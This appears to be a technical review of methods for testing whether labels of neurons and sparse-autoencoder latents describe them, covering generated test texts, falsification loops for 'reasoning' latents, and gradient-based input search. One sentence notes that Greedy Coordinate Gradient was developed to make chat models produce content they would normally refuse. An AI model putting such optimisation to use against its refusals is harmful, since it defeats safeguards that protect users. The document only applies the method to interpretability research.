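Many of the fitting sentences that left a neuron silent contain perfectly ordinary examples of the labelled concept:

| Label, shortened | Neuron activates on | Neuron is silent on |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" |
| Colour words | "violet" and "pink" | "magenta" |
| Names of scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking |
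| Technology, especially Linux and robots | Raspberry Pi | Ubuntu |
| The word "most" and comparisons | "most people" | "the most talented artist" |

The average F1 score was 0.56, with an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's labels contained information about their neurons. Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of only -0.1 with the simulation score. A weak correlation is partly expected because all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, but it means that within this range, a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label.

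Huang and colleagues give an example of an error that their test detects but simulation misses. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that "2001" appears in any of the five random excerpts used in simulation. About half of the sentences written from the label mention "2001", so the label's precision is 0.50.

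The precision of 0.50 depends on giving the two years equal weight. In a corpus where "2000" was nine times as common as "2001", 90% of the texts that fit the label would activate the neuron. Precision on generated texts measures how well a label holds across the cases a language model generates. This is useful for finding errors, but it doesn't show how often the label fails on ordinary text.

Ambiguous labels also cause problems for texts written from them. More than 30% of GPT-4's neuron labels contain the phrase "related to", and others name a general category followed by "specifically" and a narrower one. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. A language model that writes test sentences from this label has to decide. If it includes question marks and the neuron doesn't activate on them, that may reflect the model's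 decision rather than an error in the label. Huang and colleagues checked each sentence by hand, but this is usually impossible in an automated pipeline that scores thousands of labels.

The error rates don't carry over to latents, which are meant to be easier to label than neurons. EleutherAI's results suggest that labels of latents fail in the same direction, but they don't show how often.

### Finding fitting texts instead of writing them

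Turner, Jermyn and Batson argue in a July 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that texts written by a language model have blind spots that are hard to predict. They instead had Claude rate existing text from 0 to 10 for its relevance to a concept. Claude then only had to recognise the concept, and the corpus determined which forms of it appeared and how often.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of four well-known latents from an earlier Anthropic study. Too few snippets mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge to test the latent for it. The other three latents had labels about brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The researchers ran each snippet within a context of 2,048 tokens, so a lack of earlier text probably doesn't explain why a latent stayed silent.

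All three latents did not activate on most of the snippets that contained their concept, even those that Claude rated highly relevant. The brain-sciences latent did not activate on any token of a passage that Claude rated 10, about proteins that inhibit nerve fibre growth in the central nervous system. Another latent in the dictionary, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, however, activated on every snippet that Claude rated 9 or 10 for tourist attractions.

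Turner, Jermyn and Batson define a latent's sensitivity as the share of relevant snippets that activate it, but they chose the snippets using a label, so the measure is a form of label precision. A low value could mean that the latent is unreliable, or that "brain sciences" is too broad a label for it. They conclude that the labels did not describe the latents perfectly and that several latents may together represent a broad topic. Their method also needs a corpus with enough examples of the concept, as the Golden Gate Bridge example shows.

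### Leaving the label out of the prompt

Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu test latents without using their labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They show a language model some texts that activate a latent and ask it to write more of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it, and a badly worded label can't cause a low value.

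For each latent, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 activating examples. They took ten from the strongest activations and sampled the other five with probabilities weighted by activation strength. They cut each example down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side, and marked the tokens that activated the latent. They then gave these examples to GPT-4.1-mini and told it to write ten new texts that kept whatever the examples had in common, varied only in the ways the examples varied, and matched their diversity. For one latent, which activated on the word "resource" in text about programming, the new texts included a question about setting up the resource directory of a Python application.

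Tian, Tian and Hu describe this as measuring sensitivity "as if we had a perfect explanation". Let $E$ be the set of texts that a reader couldn't distinguish from the latent's activating examples. Sensitivity estimates the probability that the latent activates on a text from $E$. A label that fit exactly the texts in $E$ would therefore have precision equal to the latent's sensitivity.

Real labels often cover more than $E$. Suppose a latent has a sensitivity of 0.9, but only half of the texts written from its label belong to $E$, and the latent activates on 10% of the rest. The generation score will be about 0.5, although the latent is quite reliable on texts that resemble its examples. Something like this happened in early experiments by Tian, Tian and Hu. When they added automatically written labels to the prompt alongside the examples, the new texts became less likely to activate the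 latents. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise. They give no figures for this comparison, but the result fits what Huang and colleagues found for neurons.

The ideal label can only capture patterns that the reader notices in the examples. If a latent reliably detects a subtle pattern that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor a person notices in 15 short examples, the new texts may lack it, and the latent will then look insensitive. The examples also favour strong activations, so the method doesn't test contexts in which a latent usually activates weakly.

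### Interpretable latents with low sensitivity

The main experiment used an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The autoencoder reads layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and has about a million latents, of which an average of 107 are active at a time. Tian, Tian and Hu sampled 10,000 latents and kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of their own examples after shortening.

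Most of the 2,061 scored well on sensitivity, but the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. The researchers compared them with the interpretability score from *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. This score is a form of detection score based on 14 passages, four from the latent's activating passages and ten random. A score of at least 0.9 means the judge got at least 13 right.

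Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of 0.9 or more, 82 (6.1%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. Because the SAEBench test uses random passages, a label can easily pass it even if its latent doesn't activate on many texts that fit the label.

With only ten new texts per latent, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If a latent activates on 70% of such texts, and the ten texts are independent, it has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less is under 0.2%, so the 23 lowest-scoring latents are much stronger evidence. Eight of them scored 0, but the researchers note that three of these may have done so because the new texts began immediately with the words meant to activate the latent.

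About 30% of the generated texts had this early placement, with five or fewer tokens before the first token that was supposed to activate the latent. The real examples usually had ten. Most of these generated texts still activated their latents, but texts failed more often when little came before that token. A fairer test would require a longer opening or place each generated text after unrelated prose.

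### Whether the silent texts really resemble the examples

A text that fails to activate a latent is a problem for the label only if it belongs with the latent's activating examples. To check whether their generated texts did, Tian, Tian and Hu had people compare 102 texts with a latent's activating examples, without telling them where each text came from. Of these, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the latent, 24 were real activating texts, and 16 were generated texts for some other latent. All the latents had interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

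The annotators rated 79% of the 62 failing texts "indistinguishable" from the examples and only one "unrelated". They rated 83% of the real activating texts "indistinguishable". They rated all 16 texts for other latents "unrelated" or "weakly related", so they did not accept every text.

This is good evidence that most of the failures were genuine, but the samples are small. The percentages correspond to 49 of 62 texts and 20 of 24, which is compatible with a true gap of 20 points between the two rates. One author helped annotate, but this matters less than usual because the annotators couldn't see the category.

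Generated texts may also be too similar to each other or to the examples. If a language model copies phrases from the examples, the latent may activate merely because the wording is familiar, and sensitivity comes out too high. If the ten new texts are near copies of each other, they amount to one test repeated ten times. The researchers looked for the longest run of tokens that two texts shared, counting only runs that ended on the tokens meant to activate the latent:

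| Pair of texts for the same latent | Share at least 2 tokens | Share at least 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two real activating texts | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| One generated and one real | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |

GPT-4.1-mini rarely copied long passages, but its texts resembled each other more than real ones did. The researchers had already reduced the problem by requesting all ten texts in one query, which gave more variety than separate queries. Shared wording doesn't capture all similarity, because ten differently worded sentences could all describe the same typical situation. A latent that activates in typical situations but not in unusual ones would then get a high score.

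### The effect of the filters and of dictionary width

The second filter removes latents that don't activate on their own examples once these are cut to 21 tokens. Such a latent probably needs more context, so its failure to activate on short new texts would be little evidence against its label. But the filters also remove rare latents and those that depend on long contexts, which could be the hardest to describe. The 6.1% rate therefore applies to common latents with simple triggers, and the 79% of sampled latents that failed the filters might behave quite differently.

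The filter for shortened examples removed 36% of latents on average across 112 smaller autoencoders from the SAEBench collection, and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98, according to the appendix by Tian, Tian and Hu. Some of the low scores it removed would have been artefacts of short texts, but others could have been real failures, and the method can't separate the two.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The decline remained when the researchers changed the cutoff for shortened examples and when they adjusted for how often latents activate. The filter excluded 51% of latents from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the larger ones, so the larger dictionaries did worse even though their latents were more heavily filtered.

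The researchers report that wider dictionaries did worse in all seven designs they tested, but the evidence from the smaller autoencoders is less convincing. For Gemma 2 2B, the appendix shows the unfiltered average falling from 0.92 with about 4,000 latents to between 0.78 and 0.89 with 65,000, depending on the design. After filtering, the averages at both widths are between 0.98 and 0.99, so most of the decline in this group comes from latents that the filter removes.

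Width may also not be the cause of low sensitivity in every design. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 with paraphrases of activating texts. For rare latents, sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.50 when they raised the number of latents allowed to be active from 32 to 128, but it hardly changed with width. Tian, Tian and Hu found the opposite relation in Gemma Scope, where autoencoders of the same width had higher average sensitivity if more latents were active. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different autoencoder designs and kinds of test text, and the first result concerns only rare latents. But they make it risky to predict from width alone how often a latent will fail to activate on texts like its own examples.

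## Searching for both kinds of counterexample with a language model: the test of "reasoning" latents

Texts written to fit a label can reveal silent counterexamples but not activating ones. Ma and colleagues had a language model search for both kinds when they tested latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually label a latent "reasoning" because it is much more active on chain-of-thought text, which works through a problem step by step, than on ordinary text.

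In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues looked for latents that activate on vocabulary that reasoning models consistently use when they reason. They reported that steering with these latents, which means artificially strengthening them while the model writes, raised benchmark scores by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer.

Chain-of-thought text contains more inference than ordinary text, but it also contains more instances of "Let", "So" and "Wait". Either method could therefore misidentify a latent that responds only to one of these words, such as "Wait", as a reasoning latent.

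### What a reasoning latent would have to do

Ma and colleagues call a latent a genuine reasoning latent only if it meets three criteria. *Reasoning specificity* requires it to activate reliably on reasoning in many domains and much less on other text. *Non-spurious correlation* requires it to stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases common in reasoning corpora, such as "therefore". *Semantic invariance* requires its activation to remain stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary or style of the reasoning but not its logic.

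These criteria suggest looking for counterexamples in ordinary text that uses the vocabulary of reasoning, which may activate the latent, and in reasoning without that vocabulary, which may not activate it. Whether such a text is a counterexample also depends on what counts as reasoning. The group's list includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberative planning.

### Choosing the candidates

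The main experiments used three layers from each of two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They also used one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with an autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues. The reasoning text came from s1K-1.1, which has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and General Inquiry, which has about 6,000 questions from many fields. Ordinary text came from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. The group took 1,000 texts from each corpus, cut them to 64 tokens, and scored each text by the latent's highest activation on any token.

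They ranked latents by Cohen's $d$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{R}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{NR}}}{s_i}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{R}}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{NR}}$ are latent $i$'s average values on reasoning and non-reasoning texts, and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation. If a latent averages 18 on reasoning texts and 10 on non-reasoning texts, with a pooled standard deviation of 10, then $d$ is 0.8, which researchers conventionally call a large effect. Seven layers and two reasoning corpora give 14 runs, and the candidates in each run are the 100 latents with the highest $d$.

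The candidates' average $d$ ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the runs, so the scores for the two kinds of text still overlapped a lot. For one Gemma layer, the group also ranked latents by how often a random reasoning text scored higher than a random ordinary one. For the top 100 latents, this happened in only about two-thirds of pairs on average.

The candidates also depended heavily on the corpus. In each of the six Gemma layers, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates from the mathematics corpus were also candidates from General Inquiry. A latent that detects reasoning in every domain should appear in both lists, so most candidates looked doubtful even before the search for counterexamples.

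### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues next tested whether a few tokens could activate a candidate in text without reasoning. For each candidate, they ranked single tokens and sequences of two and three tokens from the reasoning corpus by the latent's average value on them. They then compared 500 ordinary texts with 500 into which they had inserted high-ranking tokens. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering three through the text, or adding a three-token sequence. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token text.

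They classified each candidate by the largest shift that any of the eight methods produced, again measured by Cohen's $d$. Adding up the 14 runs gives these shares of the 1,400 candidates, with a latent counted twice if both corpora selected it:

| Class | Shift in activation ($d$) | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
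| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

In each run, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. (The first version of the paper, from January 2026, gave the range as 59% to 94%.) The share was slightly lower, at 43%, in two further runs on older Gemma 2 models. Taking the largest of eight results inflates the effects a little, but with 500 texts on each side, chance would rarely produce a shift of 0.2.

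But the 45% to 90% range includes weak effects. A shift of 0.2 moves the average by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the latent could still be inactive on most of the altered texts. The share of candidates with a large effect, which ranged from 23% to 66%, better measures how many a few tokens can strongly activate.

Averages can also overstate how closely the altered texts match real reasoning. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model at layer 22, inserting tokens into ordinary text raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550 and closed 94% of the gap to reasoning text, where the mean was 558. The median rose only from 26 to 69, which is 36% of the way to the reasoning median of 144. This run had the smallest share of token-driven candidates, so the altered texts may come closer to reasoning in other runs.

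Another measure of token dependence orders the runs differently. The group calculated how much of each latent's activation came from its 30 most activating tokens. In all seven layers, the General Inquiry candidates were more concentrated on a few tokens than the mathematics candidates, yet in six of the seven they responded less to insertion. General Inquiry traces may have a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary, which would raise the concentration of any latent. Either way, a single number for how "token-driven" a latent is would be misleading.

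A latent that responds to inserted tokens may still respond to reasoning too. The word "therefore" is decent evidence that a text contains an inference, so even a latent that combined many signs of reasoning might respond to it. Insertion shows that the latent wrongly activates when the word appears without reasoning. To find out whether it responds to reasoning without the word, a researcher has to remove the word and keep the reasoning.

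### The falsification loop

The loop does this for the context-dependent candidates, which the inserted tokens had not explained. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each run, for a total of 248, and used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. Each round has four steps:

1. Gemini receives the tokens and short sequences that most activate the latent, some reasoning texts that strongly activate it, and its value on each token of those texts. From these, Gemini proposes a hypothesis about the pattern that activates the latent.
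2. Gemini writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. These are candidate activating counterexamples to the label "reasoning".
3. Gemini writes five paraphrases of reasoning texts that strongly activate the latent, with instructions to keep the content and the reasoning but change the vocabulary, syntax or style. These are candidate silent counterexamples.
4. The target model reads all ten texts, and a program compares the latent's highest value on each with fixed thresholds.

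The loop stops when it has at least three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then reviews the evidence and classifies the latent as either a genuine reasoning latent or a confound, meaning it responds to something that merely accompanies reasoning.

The thresholds depend on the latent's maximum $M$ on the original reasoning samples:

$$\text{activating: } \max_t f(x,t) > 0.5\,M, \qquad \text{silent: } \max_t f(x,t) < 0.05\,M$$

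If $M$ is 40, an activating counterexample must have an activation above 20, and a silent counterexample must have one below 2. The silent threshold is strict, because a paraphrase of a text that reached 40 must lower the activation by more than 95%.

The group improved the search for silent counterexamples between versions of the paper. In the first version, Gemini wrote new reasoning texts that avoided the suspected pattern, but a new text might fail to activate the latent because its subject was different. The later version used paraphrases of texts known to activate the latent. A faithful paraphrase keeps the subject, so if the latent stays silent, the change of wording is the likely cause.

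Each success also supports Gemini's hypothesis, because text with the pattern activated the latent or text without it did not. But the loop includes no separate attempt to refute the hypothesis, so it tests Gemini's replacement labels much less severely than it tests the label "reasoning". The loop is enough for rejecting a label, but not for an agent meant to write a better one.

Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as genuine, and it classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. It also classified none of another 117 latents, from Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, as genuine. Three-quarters of the latents needed no more than two rounds of search. For three latents, the search ran for all ten rounds, so it may never have found three counterexamples of each kind. These figures on rounds cover only 153 latents, although the appendix says they cover all the context-dependent latents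 from the main experiments.

### One counterexample of each kind

The appendix prints texts for 20 latents from layer 22 of the smaller Gemma 3 model. Latent 4010 activates strongly on a chain of thought about Olivia, who has 7 marbles and finds 2 more. The narrator says they need to consider how many she started with and then account for the others.

An activating counterexample begins "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." The rest is about paper towels and a messy kitchen. A silent counterexample keeps the marble addition problem but begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally." It then adds the 2 marbles to get 9, but the latent doesn't activate.

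In Gemini's interpretation, latent 4010 activates on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", with a value of about 677 whether the text is about a problem or a chore. The phrase is longer than the three-token sequences that the group inserted, which may explain why inserting tokens had not exposed this pattern. A latent that responds only to a fixed phrase could therefore be classified as context-dependent.

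More than half of the 20 latents received descriptions that involve statements of purpose, need or intention, such as "I need to". The selection method may have contributed. According to the appendix, the group truncated the reasoning traces to 64 tokens. If they kept the beginning of each trace, latents that respond to the opening of a chain of thought would have been more likely to become candidates than latents that respond to later steps.

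### Who judged that the reasoning survived

A paraphrase is a silent counterexample only if it still contains reasoning, and an activating counterexample must contain no reasoning. Gemini wrote both kinds of text with instructions to meet these conditions, and it also made the final judgment on each latent. Ma and colleagues don't report having people or a separate model check the texts.

Both texts for latent 4010 are convincing, but some of the others are doubtful. In one text that activates latent 491, a narrator plans how to answer a question about the ethics of AI, beginning with the data used for training. The paraphrase omits the planning and states only the conclusion that ethical risks are most prominent when developers collect data, because a system can learn and amplify biases. The latent does not activate on this paraphrase, which is correct if it responds to planning.

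The activating counterexamples can fail in the opposite way, by containing reasoning. In one for latent 4510, a narrator who must hide before the guards return plans to reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a small knife. This is deliberative planning, which is reasoning under the group's own definition. Another text for the same latent, which gives the steps for baking a chocolate cake, is a better counterexample, although a generous reader might find some planning there too.

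These cases make the counts less reliable. A latent needs only three successes of each kind to meet the stopping rule, so one or two bad texts could change whether it does. The cases don't restore the label "reasoning", though, since most of the 20 latents also have silent counterexamples that plainly retain a calculation. A blind comparison like the one by Tian, Tian and Hu would help make the counts more reliable. Readers would judge whether each text contains reasoning, without knowing whether it had activated the latent.

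### Whether any latent could have passed

A result of zero out of 248 could mean that none of these latents detects reasoning, or that the loop would reject almost anything. A positive control, a case where the right answer is known to be "genuine", would help to distinguish the two, but Ma and colleagues report none.

As a control, researchers could train a classifier on the model's activations to recognise reasoning, with training data that includes paraphrased reasoning and ordinary text full of words like "therefore". They could then run the classifier through the loop as if it were a latent. If it survived ten rounds, the failure of the 248 latents would be much stronger evidence. If it failed within two rounds, the loop would be too harsh, or the model's activations at that layer might not separate reasoning from its usual wording.

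Another control would use latents with good labels for something simpler than reasoning. Many of these would probably fail too, because in the tests by Huang and colleagues and by Turner, Jermyn and Batson, neurons and latents often did not activate on texts that fit their labels. The loop also allows up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, and the number of attempts affects the result. The reasoning latents may therefore have failed because of a weakness of labels in general.

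The definition is also deliberately strict. A latent has to meet all three criteria, and the label "reasoning" covers everything from algebra to everyday decisions. A latent that responded to people stating what they need to work out next would count as a confound, even if "first-person planning" were an accurate label for it. The counterexamples are good evidence that "reasoning" is too broad a label for these latents, but weaker evidence that the latents have nothing to do with reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be part of how reasoning is expressed.

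Processing text that contains reasoning is also different from reasoning. The researchers measured the latents while the models processed texts that someone else had written. A model can process the statement that 7 and 2 make 9 without calculating the sum, and it may do a calculation while processing a text that contains no explicit steps. Both tests therefore evaluate the label "text that contains reasoning". A claim about the model's own reasoning would need tests in which the model solves problems.

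### Why a sparse code might favour cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why latents might respond to the vocabulary of reasoning. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns an idealised activation vector with two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random, with a Gaussian distribution spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions $v_2, \dots, v_k$, and its average squared length is 1, so $b$ sets its strength. All $k$ directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, and the dictionary $W$ contains exactly these directions. The code $z$ minimises a loss like the one used to train sparse autoencoders:

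$$\|h - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The penalty reduces the size of every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. The value of the cue in the code is therefore $z_1 = \max(a - \lambda/2,\, 0)$. The theorem limits how much of the varying part remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

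Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The bound shrinks very quickly as the number of directions grows, because the same total strength is divided among more coordinates, so each is more likely to fall below the cutoff.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ both be 1 and let $\lambda$ be 0.2. The cue keeps a value of 0.9 however many other directions there are. If the varying part is spread over 100 directions, the code keeps at most 48% of its squared size. This limit falls to 5.4% for 400 directions and 0.3% for 900. A similar theorem covers TopK codes. With 32 active latents and 10,000 directions, the code keeps at most about 7%.

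The theorem explains how a dictionary could contain every direction involved in reasoning and still produce codes that mostly record the cue. The codes lose the varying part because too little of it lies along any one direction. This differs from absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one.

The conclusion depends on assuming that the varying part has no stable direction of its own. If every piece of reasoning also moved the activation in the same direction, whatever the wording, that direction would be as easy to represent as a cue, and the same mathematics would predict a latent for it. The theorem therefore can't show that reasoning latents don't exist. Whether real models have such a direction is an empirical question.

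The other assumptions are idealised too. Real dictionaries have far more directions than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. A real encoder also computes the code in one step and may not find the best one, and the directions have to be learned during training. Ma and colleagues say their analysis is not a complete account of training. The experiments also have a simpler explanation. If a dictionary contains latents for "wait" and "First, I need to", a comparison between chains of thought and ordinary text will select them, whatever else the dictionary represents.

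### Steering, and reasoning spread over many latents

As a supplementary check, the group steered the larger Gemma model with its three top-ranked candidate latents for the mathematics corpus. At layer 22, they took each latent's decoder direction, scaled it to twice the latent's maximum activation on reasoning text, and added it to the model's activation. They tested the steered model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

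| Latent | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal in their conference abstract. The lower score is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the steering disrupted the model's answers in general. The group steered no unrelated latents for comparison and tried only one strength above zero. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether these latents play a part in reasoning, and the group itself considers steering an unreliable test of this. The scores also don't contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported, because those came from a different model and from latents chosen in a different way.

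Ma and colleagues draw conclusions only about single latents selected by comparing corpora. Some latents may respond both to a cue and to an aspect of reasoning. Information about reasoning may also be spread over many latents, or take a nonlinear form that no single latent could capture. In any of these cases, every latent could fail the loop even if the autoencoder as a whole represented something about reasoning.

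Testing latents in groups is one way to investigate this. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran two Pythia models on school mathematics problems. They took the values of a small set of latents from runs with a chain-of-thought prompt and swapped them into runs with a plain prompt. This tests how the set affects the model's output, but not whether "reasoning" describes the texts that activate it. To test the label, researchers could combine the latents' values into one score, such as a weighted sum, and run the falsification loop on that score. They would have to fix the weights before the search so that they couldn't adjust them after every counterexample.

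## Searching token by token for inputs that break a label

A language model asked for counterexamples, as in the tests of "reasoning" latents, writes texts that seem plausible and is unlikely to try a misspelling or a stray word of Spanish. Optimisation doesn't depend on a language model's guesses. A program starts from any text, uses gradients from the target model to find tokens worth replacing, and keeps the replacements that raise a numerical score. The idea comes from research on image models, where "feature visualization" means adjusting an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. Text is harder to adjust because tokens can't be changed slightly the way pixels can.

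### What the search should maximise

Let $a(x)$ be the latent's highest value on any token of text $x$, divided by its maximum on a reference corpus. Let $p_L(x)$ be a judge's probability that the text fits label $L$, and let $C(x)$ measure how improbable the text is. A search for activating counterexamples would maximise

$$J_{\text{act}}(x) = a(x) - \alpha\, p_L(x) - \lambda\, C(x)$$

and a search for silent counterexamples would maximise the mirror image:

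$$J_{\text{silent}}(x) = p_L(x) - \beta\, a(x) - \lambda\, C(x)$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much each penalty counts.

The label term keeps the search from returning texts that merely fit the label. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but its label is "the word *stop* after *don't*". A text with "don't stop" might have an activation of 1.0 and a fit of 0.98, and one with "won't stop" an activation of 0.9 and a fit of 0.05. Without the label term, the "don't stop" text scores higher, although it agrees with the label. With $\alpha = 1$, it scores 0.02 before the fluency penalty, and the counterexample, "won't stop", scores 0.85.

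The gradient can include the label term only if the judge is a differentiable model that uses the same tokens as the target model. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* also differentiates through a language model, but it optimizes the label instead of the input. It holds the latent's activations fixed and adjusts the label until the model's predictions match them. In proof-of-concept experiments, this produced sensible one-token labels for features such as animals and numbers.

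A strong optimiser will also find texts on which the judge is wrong. A person or a different model should therefore check the final texts, using thresholds for activation and fit that the researchers set in advance. A weighted sum of the two isn't enough, because a text that fits the label can still score well if its activation is very high.

The last term is usually the average cross-entropy of the text's $n$ tokens under a language model:

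$$C(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The value is low for predictable text and high for random tokens. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, measured an average of 3.7 on 12-token stretches of the Pile, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and treated anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary. Very low values can also be a bad sign, because they often come from repeating one word.

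### One step of the search

The usual method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which researchers developed in 2023 to make chat models produce content they would normally refuse. To get a gradient, the program represents the text as a table with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 for the token that is there and 0 everywhere else. If $g_{i,v}$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the entry for token $v$ at position $i$, then

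$$J(x \text{ with } v \text{ at } i) - J(x) \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$$

One backward pass estimates the effect of every possible replacement. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token text has about 600,000 of them. Each step then goes as follows:

1. For each position, the program lists the tokens with the best estimates, for example the top 512.
2. It creates a batch of new texts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from these lists.
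3. It runs every new text through the model and computes its exact score.
4. It keeps the best text and starts again from there.

The exact scores matter because the estimates are poor. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the estimates on latents of Gemma 2 2B. Among the top 1,024 candidates, replacements that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest gains were more common near the top. The estimates were also too low for many useful punctuation and formatting tokens.

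When a latent is inactive, its value stays at zero under small changes to the input, so the gradient is also zero and gives the search no direction. The search can instead use the encoder's output before the ReLU or threshold, which still shows how far the latent is from activating.

The search can also get stuck on a text that no single replacement improves. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting text, the best and worst final activations typically differed by 20% of the corpus maximum. One failed run is therefore little evidence that no counterexample exists.

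### A frontier of activation against fluency

The right value of $\lambda$ differs between latents and nobody knows it beforehand, so Thompson and colleagues use several. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation, keeps eight texts at once, each with its own $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, every text produces 32 variants by the steps above, and the program pools all 256 and picks the best one for each $\lambda$. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one text, which helps it escape dead ends. The result is a Pareto frontier, a set of texts in which none has both a higher activation and better fluency than another.

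Three texts from the frontier for a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B show the effect of $\lambda$. The last three columns give the activation minus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy:

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "KESTON has not escaped entirely un" | 4.61 | 4.05 | 4.21 | 2.59 | **0.56** |
| "TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un" | 6.00 | 6.46 | 5.35 | **2.77** | -0.46 |
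| "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" | 6.78 | 9.59 | **5.82** | 1.99 | -2.81 |

Each text is the best of the three for one value of $\lambda$. Comparing the texts along the frontier also helps with interpretation, because the words that remain from the fluent end to the nonsensical end ("not", "escaped", "entirely", "un") are probably the ones that matter.

Thompson and colleagues studied neurons and other directions in the model, and left sparse autoencoder latents to later work. They ran the search 60 times on a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". It found the misspelling "exmaple", the Spanish "ejemplo", and combinations such as "ie for example". The texts it found with a cross-entropy of about 4 activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. The highest activation ranged from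 2.4 to 10.2 across runs.

Nearly every text that activated this neuron above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, so these texts would support the label "phrases that introduce examples". Many unrelated texts activated it more weakly. Counterexamples to the label would be among these weaker cases, but a search that only maximises activation moves away from them.

The advantage of optimisation over searching a corpus also depends on how odd the text is allowed to be. Thompson and colleagues tested 50 random directions in each of seven layers, and unrestricted optimisation reached the highest values. When they required a cross-entropy below 6, a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better than optimisation.

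### Results on sparse autoencoder latents

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, applied evolutionary prompt optimisation to 205 latents of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They picked the latents by hand to include rare and common ones, ones with narrow and broad vocabularies, and ones that respond to single tokens and to whole passages. The search started from random web text and maximised each latent's activation. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing.

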